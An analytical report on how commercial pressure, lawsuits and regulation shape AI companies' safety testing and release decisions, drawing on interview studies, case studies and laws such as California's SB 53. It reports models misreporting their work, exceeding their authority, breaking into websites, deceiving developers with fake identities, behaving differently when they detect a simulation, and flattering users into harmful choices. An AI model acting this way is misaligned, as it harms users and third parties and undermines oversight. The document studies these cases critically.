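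Interviews provide much less evidence on whether lawyers discourage written records. Ten of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said that their organisations kept no official documentation of fairness requirements. One said that everything passed through internal meetings. None of the quoted interviewees blamed lawyers for the lack of records, although it would suit a lawyer who feared that a plaintiff might read the company's files. Most worked in teams of four to 12 people, who may have found it easier to talk.

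Legal privilege could have a larger effect, because in many countries a company can keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit. It might therefore ask its lawyers to commission a safety test, hoping to keep bad results private. This might fail, since the protection is usually stronger for the lawyers' advice than for the underlying facts.

Five of the six studies describe their interviewees' jobs, and none of the five lists a lawyer. The engineers and data scientists interviewed might not know why the legal department wanted to commission a test or edit a report. It is plausible that legal advice keeps bad results off the record, given the incentives that liability creates, but these interviews neither support nor refute the idea.

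### How far the interviews can be trusted

The six studies reached different kinds of people, and few who decide on a release.

| Study | Interviewees | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reuel and colleagues | 10 people at model developers | Small organisations, developers outside Europe and North America |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | 19 people, most of whom built products on existing models | Developers of the underlying models |
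| Ren and colleagues | 17 people in China, average age 26, more than half with under a year of red teaming | Senior managers |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 26 people, with about 4.5 years' experience on average | Legal and sales staff |
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 22 people in eight countries, 15 of them PhD students | People working in industry |
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 people in Ireland and the UK, from the researchers' own networks | Machine-learning engineers |

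People who agree to an interview may be unusually unhappy at work. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees are unhappy, and half of them agree to be interviewed, compared with a tenth of the others. The researchers would then interview ten unhappy employees and eight others, and could conclude that most of the staff were unhappy.

The bias can also run the other way, because employees with the most damaging stories may stay silent if they have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry and 60 others. Three of the 16 accepted, compared with 19 of the 60, and no one knows what the other 13 from industry would have said.

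A striking statement may also describe something rare. Suppose that only one company in 20 aims to be the second least compliant. A study that interviewed one person from each of 17 randomly chosen companies would have a 58% chance of including at least one of them. The engineer's remark is therefore evidence that someone in the industry reasons this way, but very weak evidence of how many others do. Larger counts are also imprecise. If Boufaied and colleagues had chosen their 26 interviewees at random, the 16 who left fairness out of decisions would be consistent with a true share between about 43% and 78%. The interviewees were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

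Surveys are better for estimating how common a practice is, but they rely on short answers. In the survey of product staff by Smith, Luka and colleagues, 30% had tested for bias. That figure does not show whether the other 70% lacked time, skill, permission or a reason to test.

Interviewees can also be wrong about other people's motives. A red teamer may take a manager's hint to move on as an attempt to protect the launch, while the manager thinks the testers have made their point. None of the six studies reports a dispute from both sides.

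Even so, some accounts deserve more weight than others. The engineer who described the "second least" strategy and the developer who admitted to playing down bias both gave unflattering accounts of their own companies. People have less reason to invent a story that makes their employer look bad than one that flatters it, although a disgruntled employee might. The accounts of tests losing out to deadlines, customers' requests and profit are also more credible because they came from people in different countries and jobs, recruited by separate research teams. But interviewees, often the same people, also complained about poor data, unclear definitions and missing methods, so the interviews do not support a purely commercial explanation.

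How researchers ask a question can also shape the answer. Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams balanced fairness against deadlines and features, which invited people to describe a conflict. Reuel and colleagues showed interviewees plots of the reporting trends before asking what explained them. The developer's remark about playing down bias fits the decline in bias reporting, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because the developer had just seen that decline plotted. An email or memo written when the decision was made would not have this weakness.

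## Individual releases and internal documents

Records of a single decision can show which criteria a company weighed and which one prevailed more directly than interviews can. Companies rarely publish such records, and usually only after something has gone wrong. One of the most detailed is OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Two days after the rollout, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It added corrective instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next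 day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that week, describes how the company tested updates and why it launched this one.

| Test | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | A bad result could block a launch |
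| Tests for false statements and deception | How the model misleads users | Mostly tracked progress |
| Hands-on checks by expert staff | Whether the model felt right in use | Some testers had doubts, and OpenAI overruled them |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Favourable, and decided the launch |

None of these tests measured sycophancy before the release, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

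A lack of methods does not explain the gap well. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of sycophancy tests. It also cites a 2023 Anthropic study, which found that people often preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The listed tests mostly check whether a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, so they might have missed a model encouraging users to stop taking medication. But OpenAI said within a week of the rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

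The user trial, which measured whether users liked the update, was a poor substitute because training on user approval had helped to cause the problem. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

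A larger trial would have had the same problem. Suppose users approve of 70% of the old model's answers in ordinary conversations and 74% of the new model's. In one conversation in 100, a user wants support for a dangerous plan. The old model argues against the plan and gets approval 50% of the time, while the new one agrees and gets approval 90% of the time. Overall approval rises by about 4.4 percentage points, and 0.4 of those points come from the conversations in which the new model does harm. An ordinary fault, such as a crash, would have lowered approval.

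The case also complicates the prediction that companies mainly neglect harm to outsiders, because the people most at risk from the April update were ChatGPT's own users. Users are less likely to complain about a chatbot that tells them they are right than about one that wrongly refuses their requests.

OpenAI does not mention revenue in its account, and a good user trial is evidence both that a product is useful and that it will sell. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither statement mentions deadlines or competitors. Georgetown Law notes that earlier in the month of the update, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing, and that OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before release. This timing does not show that haste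 caused the failure, because more time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers is also easier to criticise in hindsight. The testers' doubts were vague, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. Some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

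A count of system cards would not have included this update, even though it changed a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI publishes system cards for big new launches, and it had expected this update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged for anyone to verify them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that August, included a section on sycophancy, and lawsuits over users' mental health later led to further tests. By September 2026, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before OpenAI's staff used it.

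Progress on related harms was slower. In its governance framework of May 2026, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. Harmful manipulation is the framework's closest category to a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions, though it also includes political influence campaigns and so is broader than sycophancy.

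### Meta's rules for its chatbots

OpenAI's written rules prohibited the behaviour, although its launch tests did not check for it, whereas Meta's written rules allowed it. In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was genuine. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products, as the software developer Willison (2025) explains.

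The standards permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Salon (2025) quotes one of the acceptable answers, an intimate compliment to an eight-year-old. The standards also let chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

A chatbot tested against these standards would have passed even if it flirted with a child. A developer could run such a test carefully and publish a high score that misled readers who assumed the rules were sensible. Any safety score that counts violations of a developer's unpublished rules has the same problem.

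Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the standards, so the passages were not the work of one product team alone. But approval may have meant little, since each department may have read only the parts of the long document that concerned it. A lawyer might have asked whether an answer was illegal, and an engineer whether contractors could apply the rule consistently, without either asking whether it was right.

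Meta said it had included the passage about children in error. Markey, a US senator who had already urged the company to keep minors away from its chatbots, called the inclusion inexplicable. An example that specifies a child's age is hard to write by accident, although a reviewer could overlook it. A commercial motive is plausible, since a chatbot that permits more kinds of conversation may keep users for longer, but the list of departments that approved the rules does not establish that motive. Staff messages proposing, opposing or justifying the rule would be better evidence.

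The evidence about what made Meta change the rules is stronger. It removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Four months earlier, according to Common Dreams, the children's advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had warned that the chatbot could harm children. The group may not have known about the standards, but Meta did, and it kept the passages after the warning. Willison argues that documents like Meta's standards are some of the best available descriptions of how an AI system will behave, and would like companies to be more open about them.

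### Sexualised images from Grok

Some harms fall on people who never use the product. xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users asked it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results publicly.

xAI's published evaluations had given readers little reason to expect protection. The three xAI reports in the count by Reuel and colleagues, which ended in September 2025, contained nothing on sensitive content or privacy, the two categories closest to this harm. xAI may have run tests that it did not publish. If it ran none, neither cost nor a lack of methods would be a good excuse. With a photograph of a consenting adult, a tester could have tried the request in a few minutes.

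X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The subscriber limit may deter some abuse because paying users are easier to identify, but it did little for the people in the photographs, since any subscriber could still request the same edits. These people had no contract to cancel, but the images were public, so the company quickly came under pressure. Private harms, such as a hiring tool rejecting an applicant, create much less pressure.

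In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely halted a sexual "adult mode" for ChatGPT before its launch, saying it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate conversations with AI affect users and society. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, describes worries among employees and investors about minors, unhealthy emotional dependence and the company's mission. An investor might object because the product could hurt children, because a scandal could reduce the company's value, or both. The case shows that commercial interests can help stop a product as well as speed one up.

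### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also test a model but publish the results too late for many of the people who need them. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the model still had no model card on 9 April. A week earlier, a Google DeepMind spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

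If that is true, Google had safety results at launch and published only the results that helped sell the model. The delay could be innocent, because a safety report needs careful wording and review by several departments, while a benchmark score fits in a chart. Google also published a card later, so this was a short delay rather than concealment. But Google controlled the launch date and chose to release the model to customers before publishing the report.

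The delay mattered because the model was near expert level on several biological and chemical tests, as Reed and colleagues later showed. Customers and researchers could not assess that risk in the weeks they were deciding whether to use the model.

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers pledged to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, limitations, the results of adversarial testing and effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias". But Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias declined after 2023.

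Google made similar promises to the G7 in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments allow a company to withhold information about its safety evaluations if publishing it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself how to weigh its commercial interests against that benefit. The commitments also ask companies to share more detailed information with their home governments. Google did not tell Nolan and Kahn whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government institutes that test AI models, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British one.

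Other developers also published safety reports late. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, weeks before the system card, and Georgetown Law notes that the company also launched GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan and Kahn that standards were falling because companies were under pressure to be first and best. Her explanation fits the simultaneous delays at rival companies. But she was judging from the outside, and nobody has published an internal email or memo that explains why Google's report was late.

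### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest apparent case of a company putting safety ahead of sales is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The company had planned to release the model in both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

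Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to exceeding its authority. She said it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the Journal story, also notes that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

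OpenAI therefore gave up something that customers would have paid for. The timing was also awkward because its annual developer conference began the next day. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models in response. Jackson also considers the suspicion that OpenAI staged the decision to make its technology look powerful, but points out that this would have been risky advertising because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models.

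However, both of the failed criteria matter to customers. If an AI agent repairing a company's payroll software falsely reports that it has tested the repair, the company may pay its staff the wrong amounts. If the agent changes a second system without permission, the company has another fault to find. So even a sales manager who cared nothing about outsiders could have opposed the release.

Jain treats safety and usefulness as parts of one judgement. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reports that she described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and "avoiding laziness" when the task becomes difficult. An agent that asks for permission at every step is safe but irritating to use, so the acceptable amount of overreach depends partly on how much persistence customers want. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*,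 an Associated Press story in Japan Today, similarly describes OpenAI as balancing the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour.

Outsiders also had a stake in the decision. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, that summer, and had entered an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. A more persistent model might have caused more such incidents. By then, these incidents threatened OpenAI's business as well. It had paused training, its executives faced questions from governments, and an executive was due at a White House meeting the day after the announcement.

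The decision probably cost OpenAI much less than permanently giving up a profitable product would have. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model, according to Jackson, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that version replaced most of the sales that GPT-6.1 would have made, OpenAI lost a few weeks' advantage over its competitors, which still matters in a market where customers switch quickly. The case therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if a safety problem had no quick solution.

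OpenAI treated its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, differently. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by some weeks, partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and partly to allow more time to make the launch safe. OpenAI released the model in September. Astra's dangerous capability led to a delay and more safeguards, whereas the later model, which misled its users and exceeded its instructions, did not reach the market. The difference fits the idea that customers' interests matter, but it also has a technical reason, since a developer can put filters around a capable model,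 while an unreliable one may need more training.

On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the released model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, however, the model was more likely than its predecessor to stay within its authorised scope.

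These results matter because Jain described GPT-6.1's failure as a decline from its predecessor. If OpenAI mainly required a new model to be no worse than the last one, any fault in the last one was acceptable in the new one. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would also have disrupted customers who relied on it, whereas nobody yet relied on GPT-6.1. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that OpenAI can remove a released model, but in that case an earlier version was ready and users were complaining.

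The shelving does show that OpenAI acted on part of its promise after the GPT-4o failure. In May 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and 16 months later deception was part of the reason it stopped a release. But commercial conditions had also changed. ChatGPT in 2025 mainly answered questions, while Astra could operate software for customers, so dishonesty about its actions could harm them more. A better test of whether safety can override revenue would be a release that OpenAI stopped because of harm its customers would not notice, such as a hiring tool's bias against the applicants it rejects.

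### How cases become public

The GPT-4o update shows that developers do not always test for harms they know about, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that they do not always release models that would sell. These cases cannot show how often either happens, because the public learns about an unusual selection of decisions. Reporters covered the GPT-4o update because users posted absurd conversations, and the Meta standards because someone leaked them. An update that made a chatbot slightly worse for one group of people might never attract attention.

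Companies' good decisions can also stay hidden. OpenAI's non-profit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay or stop releases. During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and on many other occasions had asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, treats this as limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its job. The testimony became public because of a lawsuit between former colleagues. A company without such a dispute might have made similar decisions without outsiders hearing about them.

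Publicity can make a company seem to ignore its safety testers more often than it does. Suppose testers have doubts about 20 of a company's updates. The company holds back ten and launches the other ten, two of which go badly wrong. It has followed its testers' advice half the time, and eight of the ten updates it launched against that advice have caused no serious trouble. But if newspapers report both failures and only one of the ten delays, readers may conclude that the company usually ignores its testers.

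The bias could also favour the company. If it announces all ten delays, and the people hurt by the two harmful updates never discover the cause, readers see only the company's caution. To tell these situations apart, an outsider would need a list of every release that testers questioned, with the testers' reasons, the company's decision and the outcome. A company could easily keep such a list, but its lawyers might advise against it because an injured person could use the list in court.

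## Before and after changes in law, liability and company policy

When a lawsuit, a law or a new company policy has a known date, outsiders can compare the company's evaluation criteria before and after it. The comparison can provide evidence of what the company would have done under different pressure, which interviews and single cases do not establish. It can mislead if the company had already planned the change, or if another event in the same months influenced it.

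### Lawsuits over suicide and mental health

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety, Fortune (2025) reported. They also complained that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but did not use the same technology for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Copyright owners were already suing OpenAI, so liability could explain the difference. There may also be a clinical reason, since cutting off a suicidal person could make things worse.

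Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI added two criteria to the standard safety tests for future models. One is emotional reliance, when a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships. The other is mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for an October update to ChatGPT's default model and for the August version, which OpenAI tested retrospectively on the new criteria.

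| Share of answers within OpenAI's rules | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental-health emergencies (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27.3% score does not mean that ChatGPT failed most people in a crisis. That choice also exaggerates the improvement, since almost any new model would do better on questions chosen because its predecessor got them wrong. By these scores, bad answers in mental-health emergencies fell by about 90%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer bad answers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), though they agreed with one another only 71%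 to 77% of the time.

The new criteria do not seem to have drawn effort away from the old ones. Ten of the 11 older scores for prohibited content also improved, and the other, for extremism, fell by less than a point. However, ChatGPT made slightly more factual errors.

OpenAI had started work on the new tests before the Raines filed the lawsuit that seems to explain them. Some of its researchers were already studying emotional reliance when the April 2025 GPT-4o update gave the company another reason to test for it. In the GPT-5 system card, published weeks before the suit, OpenAI wrote that it was developing better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. On the day of the suit it published *Helping people when they need it most*, which reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, so OpenAI already had some way of measuring them.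 Another family had also sued an AI company over a death before the Raines did, when Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024.

The suit therefore did not create these criteria, though it may have sped up their move from research into the standard tests. It may also have influenced what OpenAI published. In October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that spring, this would be about 750,000 people. Few companies would normally volunteer such a figure, but a company facing a wrongful-death suit may want to show that it is looking for the problem. Planning documents from before 26 August would help to establish whether the suit had these effects, and the families' lawyers may obtain them.

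Later plaintiffs have made more direct allegations about commercial pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that an estate sued in December 2025 over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, alleging that Sam Altman "personally overrode safety objections" and that Microsoft approved a 2024 release knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. No court has yet tested these claims. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

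By October 2026 the lawsuits covered much more than suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight state attorneys general, who followed Florida's in June, and a California proceeding that combines many of the private cases. The states object to dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. If lawsuits create criteria, OpenAI should soon report tests for some of these harms. Tests for tax advice or critical thinking would be the strongest evidence of this, because OpenAI has had fewer other reasons to add them.

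However, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. A company can respond to that accusation by testing more or by claiming less about safety. Lawsuits also depend on someone knowing that an AI system was involved. The Raines learned this from their son's chat history, but rejected job applicants seldom find out.

### What California's law covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Chae and colleagues note that few known models pass the computing threshold, so the law does not cover most open-weight models.

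The law concerns only catastrophic risk. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that encouraged 60 people to kill themselves in separate conversations, and a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 100,000 Black women.

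The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been large enough to qualify, Google could not lawfully have released the model weeks before its system card.

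Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Under voluntary reporting, developers can omit information without disclosing that they did. But the law requires only summaries, and leaving an awkward detail out of a summary does not count as a redaction, so developers do not have to report it. Developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the law exempts from public-records requests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what such reports should contain.

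The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that tightened definitions, simplified the disclosure requirements and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, but that does not show that its lobbying caused these changes. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

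It is hard to find a change in system cards after January 2026 that SB 53 clearly caused. The leading developers were already publishing cards with sections on weapons and cyberattacks. When Anthropic announced its compliance document, it described the law as formalising practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess how the new American and European rules would affect risk management. This autumn's cards still give far more space to weapons than to bias or labour conditions, which matches the law's scope but was also true before it. Companies that used to report almost nothing, such as xAI, would be a better test of the law's effect.

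*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, describes two early disputes that suggest where the law is weak. It takes the viewpoint of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such commitments. In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the group that the company's evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. SB 53 requires a report on any "substantially modified" model, but each large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

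The other dispute concerns OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same month. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cyber capability, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were compulsory only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to measure.

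SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking precise ones. Gallagher sees this incentive in Anthropic's decision to write a separate, thinner compliance document instead of submitting its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says the voluntary policy should describe best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Separating the two documents may well make both clearer, but it also makes the more detailed promises harder to enforce. SB 53 still covers those promises to some extent, because it also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

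New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar in design to California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act should speed up reporting, but a company that already complies with California's law will probably not have to test for many new harms.

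### Persuasion and the European list

The best evidence that a law changed a criterion concerns persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its tracked risks in 2025 and partly restored in 2026. In 2023, the first version of its Preparedness Framework listed four tracked risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous behaviour by models.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The framework would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Fortune (2025) described the change as turning compulsory tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation into a voluntary consideration.

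OpenAI's reasons are coherent, since propaganda existed before AI and its effects usually build up slowly. But requiring a risk to be measurable makes the bias that the multitask model predicts part of the policy, and requiring harm to be instantaneous or irremediable excludes slow harms that people could in principle undo, however many people they affect. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that such a framework exists to track risks long before they become serious. OpenAI also had a possible commercial motive, because a model that writes and talks well is likely to be persuasive, and a high persuasion score could have delayed its release. No published record shows that this influenced the decision.

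The sycophantic GPT-4o update came ten days later. The persuasion tests would probably not have caught it, because they mainly measured whether a model could persuade people of its position rather than whether it deferred to their views.

Meanwhile, the European Union drew up its own list of risks in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which was finished in July 2025 and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's template framework (2025), based largely on the Code, has four main categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework for meeting its legal duties in California and Europe, published in May 2026, lists the same four categories and also uses the phrase "harmful manipulation" (OpenAI, 2026). California's law does not mention manipulation, so OpenAI probably included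 it because of the European Code.

Anthropic's documents support the same conclusion. The compliance framework it introduced just before SB 53 took effect listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By September 2026, its compliance documents also set thresholds for online influence campaigns. Two rivals added related criteria in documents written for regulators, so it is hard to attribute the change to competition or to one company changing its mind. But the law has so far done more to get manipulation listed as a risk than to make it a reason to block a release, since OpenAI's approach to manipulation is still at an early stage.

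The European list had itself narrowed during drafting. The table compares two criteria across the European drafts, California's law and OpenAI's frameworks, all of which cover weapons and cyberattacks.

| Document | Persuasion or manipulation | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, 2023 | Yes | No |
| EU Code, first draft, November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code, third draft, March 2025 | Yes | Optional |
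| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | No | No |
| EU Code, final text, July 2025 | Yes | Only as part of fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No | No |
| OpenAI's framework for legal duties, May 2026 | Yes | No |

Large developers argued that the drafts of the Code went beyond the AI Act and that many harms depend on how a deployer uses a model. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament replied that developers would ignore discrimination and threats to democracy if the Code made assessing them optional. Under the final text, developers must always assess the four named risks. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, but they have much more discretion over which of these to pursue.

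The narrowing suited industry, but it also has a legal explanation. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses. In hiring, these fall mainly on the tool's vendor and the employer, so the developer of the underlying model has less reason to test it for bias.

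### Commitments that depend on rivals

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions rule out simply copying the least careful company, but the clause still makes a rival's conduct part of OpenAI's safety standard, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

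In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, this time because its models were approaching or reaching the "critical" thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during development, which it presented as more than a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November it required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

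Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy went further than OpenAI's rival clause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone.

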